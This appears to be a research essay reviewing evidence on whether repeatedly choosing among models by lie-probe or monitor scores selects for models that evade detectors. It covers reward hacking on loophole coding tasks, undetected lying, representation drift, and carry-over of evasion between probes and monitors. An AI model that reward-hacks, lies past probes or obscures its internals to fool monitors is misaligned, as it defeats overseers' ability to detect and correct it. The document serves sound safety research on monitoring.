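Later studies extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues, whose limit of σ√(2K) appeared above, added the amount of data behind the score. Their full limit is

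gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p reflects how widely those comparisons apply. They tested the predicted growth with M by choosing among up to 8,192 answers, using reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gain rose roughly with the square root of log M, and the pattern was the same for an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights the same answers. For eight candidates K is only 1.20, so in this theory the number of candidates is usually the tighter limit, unless the detector has hardly any relevant training data.

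Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe to help choose among a model's answers. They asked the model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes adding that the user liked the poem and sometimes that the user disliked it. They measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by how much these additions changed the feedback. For each request, they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the feedback more sycophantic when the score was an ordinary reward model's rating, but less sycophantic when they subtracted a sycophancy probe's score from that rating.

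GPT-4 judged the feedback and had no part in the choice, so the improvement went beyond the probe's own score. This is encouraging evidence that up to 5 bits of selection with a probe can improve behaviour. However, the probe read the activations of the reward model, not those of the model that wrote the answers. The same reward model processed every answer, so a shift in the writing model's representations could not have affected the score directly. When a developer scores candidate models by probing each one's own activations, the candidates can differ in how they encode deception, so choosing among them carries a risk that this experiment did not test.

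### Choosing among checkpoints

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether developers could avoid this by keeping an earlier checkpoint. They saved about eight checkpoints per run, had each complete 240 sentences on subjects such as deception and power, and had another model score the completions for alignment. They then chose the latest checkpoint that did not score significantly worse than a matching model trained on secure code.

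Emergent misalignment appeared in seven runs. In five of them, the chosen checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the task, and the average across all seven was 93%. Choosing a checkpoint worked much less well with reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early. Of the 11 models that had a passing checkpoint, none had made 90% of its training progress by that point.

A checkpoint that passed the test could still be misaligned. The researchers gave two of the models instructions that encouraged bad behaviour. Under three such instructions, the chosen checkpoint of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained version and 21 to 27% for the version trained on secure code. The chosen checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its secure version. When told to be evil, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36%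 for the secure version and 74% for the fully trained one.

The Qwen checkpoint had kept much of its misalignment, but there is no sign that anything in it served to hide this. The test did not cover the conditions in which the model misbehaved, so the checkpoint would probably have passed more questions of the same kind too. The selection rule also favored the latest checkpoint that passed, which tends to be the one closest to failing. A developer could leave a margin by choosing an earlier checkpoint, though this would mean losing some skill, and could test the choice under different instructions.

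In other cases, the checkpoints are so similar that noise largely determines which one scores best. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured ordinary task accuracy across runs with 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints each. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points. The researchers split the test questions in half, chose the checkpoint that did best on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint of the run. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the questions used to choose it and 0.05 points better on the others.

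Across 60 runs on mathematics, choosing checkpoints with about 300 validation examples instead of 32 raised accuracy on separate test questions by 0.32 points. Even then, the chosen checkpoints were not clearly better than the last ones (estimated gain 0.01 points, 95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Choosing by validation loss, a less direct measure of accuracy, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint.

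A choice among 31 checkpoints can carry almost 5 bits, but here nearly all of the apparent gain came from which questions were in the test. A developer who picks the model with the lowest probe score from a group of similar models could easily have the same problem, and reusing the questions in later rounds would make it worse. The noise would also hinder selection for evasion, since a candidate that was slightly harder for the probe to read would often lose to one that had easier questions. Separately trained models are likely to differ more than checkpoints from one run, so a choice among them can select for larger real differences in honesty or in how well the probe can read them.

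## How repeated rounds could favour changes that defeat many detectors

Choosing once among eight models has little effect, so the concern about selection depends on what happens over many rounds. If each winner passes on whatever made its score low, small advantages add up. If several detectors also share a weakness, a developer who selects with one of them may gradually make the others less effective too.

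*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, 2025) describes a hypothetical case of this. An AI agent with a long-term memory keeps changing as it works, and some copies become misaligned. Whenever lie detectors fire, the developers adjust the training settings until the firing stops. Each correction works a little less well than the last, because the developers never remove agents whose misalignment the detectors miss. The paper's more general Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that an aligned system will usually become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with "fixed and unreliable metrics". The researchers themselves guess that the hypothesis is either false or harmless in practice.

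The same worry came up in an online exchange about using interpretability tools only as a filter. One participant suggested that this would make the tools harder to defeat than putting them in the loss, because the feedback loop is looser. Another participant agreed that filtering exerts much weaker pressure, but argued that enough rounds of training and filtering could eventually end in the same failure, especially if the tools never improve and the developers learn nothing new. They added that people searching for a model that passes may optimise differently from gradient descent, so the two processes might not lead to the same result.

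### What the next round inherits

Animal breeders predict the effect of one round of selection with the formula R = h²S. S is the selection differential, the gap between the chosen animals' average and the whole herd's. The heritability, h², is the share of that gap that passes to the next generation, and R is the resulting change in the average. If a developer keeps the lowest-scoring of eight models, S is 1.42 standard deviations on average. If half of that carries over, the next eight models will score 0.71 standard deviations lower on average than the last eight.

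The Price equation, which biologists use to account for change in any population, shows where the other half goes:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is any property of the models, such as the probe score, and w is a model's number of descendants divided by the average number. When the developer keeps one model out of eight, w is 8 for the winner and 0 for the rest. The covariance is then the winner's θ minus the average θ, and the second term is the change in θ from the winner to the models trained from it. If the developer starts afresh and nothing carries over from the winner, the second term cancels the first.

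*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods fit this framework. Frank presents the framework as a way of dividing up change, not as a hypothesis about the world. It therefore applies to AI models as well as animals, but a developer cannot use it to predict how large either term will be.

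Whether hard-to-read internals carry over from one round to the next depends largely on what the developer keeps. Continuing to train the selected model preserves many accidents of its training run, including any that made its internals hard to read. Reusing only the training recipe probably loses most of them. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times while letting it choose its own rewards. The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet one model professed love for the universe, another became a Party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated word salad. Ordinary training has a fixed target and presumably varies less, but a developer who reruns a winning recipe still can't count on getting the same model.

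If the developer does continue training from the winner, and that training happens to reward a habit the winner shows only occasionally, the habit might become common in later models. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates how a model's starting point affects reinforcement learning, including through "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which an early lead tends to grow.

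Clymer and his co-authors included inheritance in a simulation of 10,000 agents. Each agent started out aligned, had its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step, and was either detectable or undetectable. At each step, the simulation removed the detectable misaligned agents and replaced them with aligned agents whose traits were copied from values present in the population. An undetectable agent could therefore replace a detectable one, but never the reverse.

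Alignment fell surprisingly slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. It fell about as much from 10 steps to 100 as from 100 to 1,000. The detectors caught many of the agents that changed quickly, which left a population that changed slowly. Agents inherited stability as well as undetectability. When Clymer and colleagues started with fewer stable agents, however, more misalignment built up before the decline levelled off. The simulation also assumed that undetectable agents already existed, so it shows how they could spread but not how they would arise.

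### How choosing on one probe changes the others

Animals have many traits, and breeding for one usually changes others. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, set out the standard way to analyse this. The multivariate breeder's equation predicts the change in every trait at once:

Δz̄ = Gβ

For a developer with several probes, z̄ is the list of each probe's average score, and Δz̄ is the change in those averages from one round to the next. The selection gradient, β, measures how strongly selection acts on each score directly, with the others held constant. G is a table whose diagonal entries are the inherited variances of the individual scores. Its other entries are the inherited covariances, which measure how much each pair of scores varies together.

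Suppose two lie probes' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the developer keeps whichever of eight models scores lowest on the first probe. On average, that model scores 1.42 standard deviations below the mean on the first probe and 0.71 below it on the second, which the developer never used. These two differences make up the selection differential, s = (−1.42, −0.71), which the lecture notes *Selection on multiple characters* define as the average after selection minus the average before it. Multiplying s by the inverse of P, the table of variances and covariances measured in the current models, removes the part of each change that is due only to correlation. The result is β = (−1.42, 0), which means that selection acts directly only on the first probe's score.

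If half of each variance and half of the covariance carry over, the next round's average scores change by:

first probe: 0.50 × (−1.42) + 0.25 × 0 = −0.71

second probe: 0.25 × (−1.42) + 0.50 × 0 = −0.36

The second probe's score falls because of the inherited covariance of 0.25. If the probes agreed only because the developer ran both on the same questions, this covariance would be zero, and the second score would return to its old average when the next round used new questions. So a correlation between two detectors' scores isn't enough to show that selecting with one will have a lasting effect on the other.

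Biologists have found two limits to such predictions. Morrissey, Parker and colleagues (2012), in *The Prediction of Adaptive Evolution*, warn that the predictions hold only if researchers account for all the factors that causally link traits to fitness. A developer who chooses purely by probe score has an advantage here over someone studying wild animals, because the developer knows the exact selection rule. But most developers will also care about skill, speed and cost, and those belong in β too. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, explains that the starting variances usually predict a few generations well but have almost no predictive power in the long run, because selection itself changes them.

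### What a lower score is made of

The second probe's score could fall because both probes detect lying and the winner lies less, or because the winner is harder for any probe to read. The breeder's equation does not distinguish between these cases, so the developer has to work out what the two scores have in common.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that differences in real misbehaviour account for 0.3 of the variance in a probe's score, differences in readability (how easily probes in general can pick up what a model is doing) account for 0.1, and noise specific to that probe accounts for 0.6. If these parts are independent and normally distributed, each contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its variance. The table gives the contributions in standard deviations of a single probe's score.

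| Source of the low score | Share of one probe's variance | Best of 8 on one probe | Best of 8 on the average of ten probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Less misbehaviour | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Less readability | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Probe-specific noise | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.13 |

Averaging ten probes cuts the variance of the noise from 0.6 to 0.06 but does not change the other two parts, because all ten probes share them. The choice therefore depends much less on luck, and selects about 47% more strongly for both honesty and being hard to read. The ratio between the two stays at three to one however many probes the developer adds.

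An eleventh probe that wasn't used in the selection would show an average fall of 0.84. Only 0.63 of this would be real improvement, so this probe would overstate the gain by a third. A developer who relied on it would avoid being misled by noise in the first ten probes, but could still be misled by a loss of readability that affected all eleven.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a system in which AI agents search for better training methods. For each type of alignment failure, the agents try to improve scores on three to five benchmarks from different sources, while another benchmark stays hidden from them. Anthropic argues that improving on all of them takes a genuine change in the model's behaviour, because overfitting one benchmark would not be enough. This is a good argument for flaws peculiar to one benchmark, but using varied benchmarks offers less protection against a change that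 affects all of them, including the hidden one.

The proportions would also change over the rounds. If selection made all eight candidates equally honest, the developer would be choosing only on readability and noise. With ten probes, the loss of readability per round would then rise from 0.21 to 0.36. On these assumptions, a developer who keeps selecting after the models have become honest gets no further benefit and makes the detectors worse.

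That result assumes that readability shifts every score by a fixed amount. In real models, being hard to read might instead shrink the signal that misbehaviour produces. An honest model would then gain almost nothing from being hard to read, because it would have no signal to shrink, and the pressure towards being hard to read would fade as the candidates improved. Which version is closer to the truth matters a great deal over many rounds, and probably depends on how often the probes raise false alarms. In a second simulation, of gradient descent, Clymer and colleagues found that a detector's noise alone made it increasingly exaggerate how aligned the model was, even with no pressure towards misalignment, because each false alarm rewarded the model for suppressing the detector a little. Selection could have a similar effect if honest models differed in how often they set off false alarms.

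### One broad change or many narrow ones

Adding probes changes which misaligned models can pass. If ten probes have unrelated blind spots and each misses one misaligned candidate in ten, only one misaligned candidate in ten billion would be missed by all ten. If one in 1,000 had a single change that made it hard for probes in general to read, such candidates would be ten million times more common, so the misaligned models that still passed would mostly have that kind of change.

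Reinforcement learning may favour general strategies for a similar reason. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to compare reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to get reward, with behaviours that earn reward without that reasoning. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough, though the rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical account of why traits become more common during training, likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. A large set of probes could have the same effect as varied environments, since a change that lowers every score helps a candidate more than one that lowers a single score. However, selection has far fewer attempts to work with than reinforcement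 learning does.

The commenter who expected pressure without gradients to defeat more probes had a similar idea, and selection is even cruder than that kind of pressure. The invented numbers above only partly support this guess. With one probe, noise specific to that probe accounts for 0.85 of the winner's 1.42 standard deviations, and readability accounts for only 0.14. Crude pressure therefore doesn't necessarily favour changes that defeat many detectors, and selection does so mainly when the developer combines many detectors.

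According to another, more reassuring comment in the same discussion, a reward model is essentially a probe on the last layer of a language model, and companies have trained against reward models without any obvious disaster for interpretability. Like Papadatos and Freedman's result, this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a reward model usually reads its own activations, not those of the model that wrote the answer.

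In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda argues that optimisation generally finds the easiest solution. A detector has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way for a model to do well. It can be much less robust if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, because it then only has to be harder to defeat than good behaviour is to learn. He says one of his own papers on steering what models learn found that this works to some extent.

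Selection most favours whichever way of scoring low varies most among the candidates and carries over best to the next round. In the invented example, honesty has three times the variance of readability, so most of the lasting improvement in score comes from greater honesty. If readability had three times the variance of honesty, the developer would lose three units of readability for each unit of honesty gained. What the next round inherits can also change this ratio. If differences in honesty came mostly from the data and differences in readability mostly from accidents of the training run, restarting from the winner's recipe would keep the gain in honesty and discard much of the loss in readability. Continuing from the winner's weights would keep both changes.

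Nanda also objects to treating interpretability as one technique that either works or fails. If linear probes fail, non-linear ones may still work, and if all probes fail, activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) may still work. The more the detectors differ, the smaller any factor common to all of them is likely to be. Experiments on whether evasion carries over between detectors have given mixed results, so it isn't safe to assume that the common factor is large or that it is negligible.

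### Refitting the probe

The obvious remedy for a representation shift is to fit a new probe to the new model. Nanda thinks this would probably work even after training against a fixed probe. Selection gives the model far less information about the old probe than training does, so refitting should work at least as well after selection.

When to refit is more contentious. The calculation by Gao and colleagues suggested that refreshing a reward model between stages of training improves the final quality. But Nanda is more worried about methods that retrain a probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, than about methods that keep it fixed. Training against a fixed probe rewards a model for moving the signal away from one direction, but if the probe keeps finding the signal again, training rewards the model for having no signal that a probe can find. Nanda accepts that regular refitting would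 probably make the method more effective, but he expects it to gradually weaken what he calls "the property of being probeable".

A model under this kind of pressure could become honest, move the signal to where a new probe can find it, or encode it so that no linear probe can read it. One commenter argued that refitting need not make the third outcome more likely, because a model that has already moved the signal will probably move it again. Nanda replied that repeated refitting would eventually break probing anyway, because it puts much more pressure on the model to make the signal unreadable. Neither had an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

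The same trade-off applies to choosing among finished models. Suppose fitting a new probe to every candidate cuts the probe-specific variance in the example from 0.6 to 0.2. The best of eight candidates then gains 0.55 in honesty instead of 0.43, but loses 0.18 in readability instead of 0.14. As with averaging, a more accurate detector increases both the gain and the loss. Unlike averaging, refitting also removes simple representation shifts, which a fixed probe would wrongly score as honesty in every round.

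A developer might get much of the benefit at less risk by selecting with a fixed probe and fitting a new one only after the last round, as a check. The new probe would not be completely independent, though. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* points out that a detector is held out only to the degree that its failures are uncorrelated with those of the detectors already used. A new linear probe would share any weakness common to linear probes, so a different kind of tool would make a better final check.

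It would also help to measure readability separately from honesty. A developer could instruct each round's winner to lie about simple facts and record how accurately a freshly fitted probe separates those lies from true answers. If accuracy fell steadily while the ordinary scores improved, some of the improvement would probably come from a loss of readability. This test would take little effort and give early warning of a broad shift that low scores could not reveal, though a model may represent lies it tells on instruction differently from lies it tells for its own reasons.

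### From hard to read to built to hide

Repeated selection could produce a broad shift in a model's representations. If a model passes only because of which questions were asked, it loses that advantage when the questions change. But differences in how readable its internals are can accumulate if they carry over between rounds, even if they serve no purpose in the model. Purpose-built concealment requires much more, because the model has to develop mechanisms for hiding its misbehaviour.

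Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, gives a reason to expect training to make a model honest before it makes the model better at hiding. Clymer hypothesises that "propensities flip faster than capabilities". A few examples may be enough to change what a model tends to do, whereas getting better at hiding in a robust and general way might require new abilities, which usually take many training steps to develop. Clymer has also suggested that a few gradient steps can weaken a detector only so much, and that making one useless might take many hundreds. These are predictions from a research proposal, and Clymer thinks existing experiments provide little evidence about them.

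The step counts do not translate directly to selection. Each round may include a full training run of many thousands of steps, in which a model could gain many kinds of abilities. But the detector does not direct any of those steps, so machinery that defeats it would have to develop by accident or for some other reason.

Defeating a detector could also make a model less capable. A lie probe may work because it reads representations that the model needs to understand its situation, and distorting them could make the model worse at writing code, for example. When Clymer and colleagues added a small performance penalty for defeating detectors to their simulation of gradient descent, alignment no longer fell to zero. They suggest that there may always be a "ridge" between an ordinary model and one that fools probes, in which case developers could train against linear probes indefinitely without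 the model learning to fool them.

A ridge of this kind would protect against obfuscation less well under selection than under training. Gradient descent moves in small steps and may never get past a region where performance is worse. Separately trained candidates don't have to cross that region, because one of them may end up on the other side. A lasting loss of performance would protect both methods, provided the developer also selects for skill, because a model that was hard to read but noticeably worse at its job would often lose to an honest competitor. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* explains that similar trade-offs arise in biology when selection pulls correlated traits in contradictory directions.

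There must also be misaligned candidates to select from. One argument for the drift hypothesis is that far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment, so random changes should usually lead to hidden misalignment. Clymer and colleagues find little support for this in current models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developers did not train to be harmless or honest, still wrote mostly benign reasoning. Clymer and colleagues also trained two models on ordinary instructions and tested whether this made them more willing to break the law to gain power or protect themselves. Llama-3-70B hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini became more willing at first and then less so, which doesn't fit a steady drift.

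Even so, inheritance could make concealment much easier to reach if concealment can develop gradually, a possibility Byrnes raised in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. In the earlier example, each of three parts appeared in 1% of candidates, so only one in a million had all three. But suppose each new part made a model certain to win its round, and all of the next round's candidates inherited that part in full. A developer choosing among eight candidates per round would then get all three parts in about 24 rounds on average, after training about 200 models.

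Assuming that a candidate with one of the parts always wins is generous, because probe scores are noisy. If each part lowered the score by 0.2 standard deviations, a candidate with one part would win about 16% of the time, only slightly more than the 12.5% expected by chance. Collecting all three parts would then take around 140 rounds and more than 1,100 models. If the parts had no effect until the others were in place, the developer's choices would not favour them, and they would spread only by chance.

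## Experiments on whether evading one detector carries over to others

A held-out detector is useful only if the changes that lower the first detector's score do not also make the held-out one fail. Several research groups have tested this by training models against a detector. Their results are evidence about how one detector's failure carries over to others, but they do not measure how much pressure towards failure comes from choosing among finished models. That pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from training.

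### A coding task with six detectors

In the most direct test, from July 2026, researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on programming problems with a loophole. The scoring checked only whether the code passed a test that the model could see, so the model could write in the expected answer instead of solving the problem. Runs that stayed honest levelled off at a score of about 60%, so there was plenty to gain from cheating. Apart from a small penalty for length, the reward was

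reward = R − λP

R was 1 if the code passed the test and 0 if it failed. P was one detector's suspicion score, between 0 and 1, and λ set the size of the penalty. In many runs λ was 1, so a hard-coded answer that passed the test earned the full reward at a suspicion score of 0 and no reward at a score of 1.

The researchers used six detectors. Four were monitors, language models that read the text and rate how suspicious it looks. A weak model (Haiku 3) and a strong one (DeepSeek-chat) each served as two monitors, one that read only the final answer and one that also read the written reasoning. The other two detectors were linear probes, one fitted to honest and hard-coded solutions to these same problems and one to different material. Each run penalised the model with one detector and held out the other five, except for control runs, which had no detector penalty.

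A detector can fail in two ways here. The researchers call it evasion when cheating answers get lower suspicion scores than before, and degradation when the detector gets worse at telling cheating from honest work. They measured evasion by the average score of the cheating answers, μ_cheat, and degradation by a quantity from signal detection theory:

d′ = (μ_cheat − μ_honest) / √((σ²_cheat + σ²_honest)/2)

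d′ is the distance between the average scores of cheating and honest answers, in standard deviations. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen cheating answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Before training, the weak monitor had an AUROC of about 0.9 and the strong one about 0.99.

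A model can evade a detector without degrading it. Suppose cheating answers score 0.8 on average and honest ones 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the developer flags anything above 0.6. If training lowers every score by 0.4, the detector flags almost nothing, yet d′ is still 4, and moving the threshold to 0.2 restores the detector's original performance. Selection is vulnerable to this kind of evasion because a developer who keeps the candidate with the lowest average score would favour one whose scores were all 0.4 lower, whether or not it cheated less. Measuring d′ separately for each candidate would distinguish this kind of evasion from degradation.

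### What carried over

The strong monitor was very hard to evade. When it supplied the penalty, the model started cheating only if the penalty was very low. The weak monitor was easier to evade, and evading one version of it carried over well to the other. Evasion carried over less consistently between different kinds of detector. Penalties from monitors slightly lowered the probes' scores for cheating. Penalties from probes lowered the monitors' scores less often, and with wide error bars.

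Degradation followed a different pattern. Most detectors lost some d′ even in the control runs, probably because the model cheated more as training went on and its answers became less like its original ones. After subtracting this loss, the researchers found that penalties from a probe degraded all the monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than they degraded the other probe. Penalties from the weak monitors degraded the probes, but penalties from the strong monitor left most of the other monitors better at telling cheating from honest work. A different kind of tool is still a sensible final check on a probe, but a developer can't assume that the probe's penalties will leave it unaffected.

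The researchers also measured how far each held-out detector's score moved when the penalised detector's score moved. On the few occasions when the strong monitor's suspicion score for cheating fell, the weak monitor's score fell by at least as much. These falls were small, often from 1.0 to 0.9, so it is unknown whether the pattern would continue if a model evaded the strong monitor completely. If it did continue, holding out a weaker detector would give little protection to a developer who selected with the best one available.

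Suspicion scores tended to fall together across detectors more than d′ did. The researchers are unsure how seriously to take this, but if the pattern is real, held-out detectors are more likely to need a new threshold than to stop working.

The largest carry-over came when training penalised the model using the version of the weak monitor that sees both reasoning and answer. The strong monitor with the same access was not used in training, yet its d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and its AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. The weak monitors and both probes ended up no better than guessing. The weak monitors rated the cheating as innocent. The strong monitors still rated it as suspicious but also gave higher scores to honest code, and the probes gave high scores to everything. A developer who checked this model with a probe or a strong monitor would have seen far too many alarms, which is much safer than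 seeing none.

These results come from a few dozen runs of one model on one kind of task, and the averages include only runs in which cheating passed 10% at some point. The researchers advise against trusting any single figure, and they cannot explain why some detectors used for the penalty degraded less than held-out ones. They think training with monitors and checking with probes, or the reverse, will often work, but that developers should test the particular pair first.

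They also found that degradation usually built up gradually, so checking the held-out detectors several times during training would give a better chance of catching it. But a developer who abandons or restarts runs because of those checks is now using the held-out detectors for selection.

Carry-over between monitors was stronger in another experiment. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a similar loophole and a penalty from one language-model judge. In three runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three held-out judges fell by 30 to 34%, with confidence intervals spanning about 12% to 51%. All four judges had performed similarly on a benchmark before training, but when each supplied the penalty in turn, the more capable ones tended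 to lose less accuracy. The researchers caution that the carry-over may only show that the judges or their instructions were not good enough. They also cite work on feedback spillover, in which training one behaviour changes another that developers meant to leave alone. For example, penalising a model's outputs can make its written reasoning less informative.

The same study helps explain why detectors fail together. The researchers simulated imperfect detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated detectors that were right 70% or 90% of the time matched or outperformed real probes and judges that were at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. In selection, they can still let a candidate pass by luck, but the next round's candidates cannot inherit that luck. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous, especially if several detectors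 make the same ones.

### Learning from a fixed set of answers

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave tested whether the outcome depends on how the model learns. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

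The researchers fitted a probe to 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. Simulated labellers assigned a value of 2 to a lie that the probe missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie that the probe caught. Given a choice between an undetected lie and the truth, they preferred the lie about 73% of the time. The probe affected training only through these labels, so its mistakes determined which lies the model would learn to prefer.

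In on-policy training, the model wrote eight answers to each question and learned from the scores that a reward model trained on the labels gave them. When the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the model lied more than 85% of the time, and the probe missed most of these lies. In off-policy training, the model learned directly from the ready-made pairs and wrote no answers during training. At realistic detection rates, it lied less than 25% of the time. Its lying increased gradually as the probe got worse, without the sudden jump that occurred in on-policy training.

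On-policy training could also produce honest models. A model trained with a probe that caught 95% of lies lied in 8% of its answers, compared with 93% for a model trained with a probe that caught 57%. Regularization with a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model that was mostly honest in this case, also reduced deception. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty cut the rate of deception from around 90% towards zero. But a more accurate reward model increased deception, because it was better at learning which lies the probe missed. The probe then had to catch about 75% of lies, instead of about 60%, before the trained model became honest.

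Many of the on-policy model's lies evaded the probe by scoring below its threshold, but they still scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

Off-policy training resembles choosing among finished models in that both allow little exploration. The on-policy runs produced 150,000 answers in groups of eight, or nearly 19,000 groups. Each group gave the model a chance to find a lie that the probe missed, and later groups built on what it had learned. In the off-policy runs, other language models had written all the answers beforehand, with no pressure to evade this probe. A developer choosing one of eight finished models is likewise choosing among models that were not adapted to the detector. The off-policy model stayed mostly honest even though it learned from tens of thousands of labels, so a single choice among eight models,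 which carries 3 bits, should be even safer.

The resemblance weakens over repeated rounds. If the developer trains the next eight candidates from the winner, the candidates are no longer a fixed set, and each round builds on any advantage found in the previous one. The process then looks more like on-policy training, though with ten updates instead of hundreds.

### Changed text and changed internals

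The probe results from these two experiments provide little evidence about representation shifts. In both the six-detector experiment and Cundy and Gleave's main results, the researchers ran the trained model's text through the original model and probed the original model's activations. The original model never changes, so a lower score must come from a change in the text. If the trained model had also begun to encode lying along a different direction, these measurements would not have detected it. An appendix to Cundy and Gleave's paper does include scores from three trained models' own activations, for 100 prompts each, but those scores came from the old probe rather than a newly fitted one. A developer with eight candidates would probe each candidate's own activations, so changes in both the text and the representations could affect the choice.

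Wong and colleagues separated changes in the text from changes in the model's internals by giving the same text to the trained and original models and measuring the difference in the probe's score, known as representation drift. When training used a probe for an ordinary reward penalty, the text changed first, and drift appeared only after cheating had become common. Drift could also occur without much cheating, so a model can become harder to probe while behaving well. A probe fitted to examples of this particular form of cheating suppressed it, but in new runs the probe's scores still drifted by −0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

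In one variant that came closer to selection, when the probe flagged an answer, the researchers dropped it from training instead of penalising it. Screening about 100,000 answers in each training run produced no representation drift. The model still learned to cheat, using kinds of answers that the probe had missed from the beginning. This fits the argument for filtering, because discarding failures leaves the detector's existing blind spots unchanged. It is encouraging that the internals stayed readable after so many decisions by the probe. But the answers in each batch came from the same weights, so the filter had little variation in encoding to act on, and separately trained models could differ much more.

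Putting a probe's score directly into the loss shifts representations much more readily. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that complied with harmful requests. Training against a frozen linear probe drove the probe's part of the loss to zero, but the models stayed harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both moved across the probe's fixed boundary and remained easy to separate from each other. New probes reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models.

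The same experiment bears on the dispute about refitting. Nanda expected that training against a regularly refitted probe would gradually make a model unreadable. The researchers updated the probe after every training step, and the models became less harmful. In a separate test, a larger model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75. New linear probes worked almost as well on the trained models as on the originals. However, training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. When the researchers fitted a new probe after each step, some of the later layers became harder to read, so longer training might still make a model unreadable, as Nanda expected.

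Detectors seem to degrade less when a probe is used only to choose among answers before training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) had a small model write five answers to each of 10,000 prompts. A probe picked the least and most toxic of the five, and the model was then trained to prefer the least toxic. On the trained model's activations, the probe that had made the choices had an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.938 for two held-out probes and 0.926 for two newly fitted ones. When a classifier that read only the text made the choices instead, the AUROC was lower, at 0.866 for the held-out probes and 0.770 for the new ones.

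The second result is surprising because nothing in that condition targeted the internals. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's choices favors preserving what the probe reads. They ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy, so the difference may be partly chance. Even so, it is a reason for concern that a detector that reads only text might affect the internals.

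Probes also get worse when models aren't trained against a detector. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two models after routine updates. Fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method, while compressing the models' weights did so in about 2%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, and those related to refusing requests were the most stable. New probes recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information had usually moved rather than disappeared.

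Refitting a probe does not always fully restore its score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a probe through reinforcement learning on a coding reward that involved no detector. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. Each round of selection includes ordinary training, so a developer whose probes got worse over ten rounds could easily blame selection for a change that would have happened without it.

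### The missing experiment

None of these studies selected among separately trained models over several rounds and then checked how the models' internals had changed. The result would matter to developers. The researcher Bronson Schoen, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, predicts that they will keep using a method that helps them unless someone shows that it causes obfuscation.

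The experiment could start from a model that cheats on a task where researchers can independently check whether it cheated, such as coding problems with a loophole and hidden tests. In each round, they would train eight candidates from the previous winner, probe each candidate's own activations, and keep the one with the lowest probe score. The score would not enter the loss, the reward or the labels. The loophole would stay open so that there was always some cheating to detect.

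The candidates would have to differ in how much they cheat, and one way to achieve this is to vary the difficulty of the problems. In Wong and colleagues' experiments without a detector, every run on hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones.

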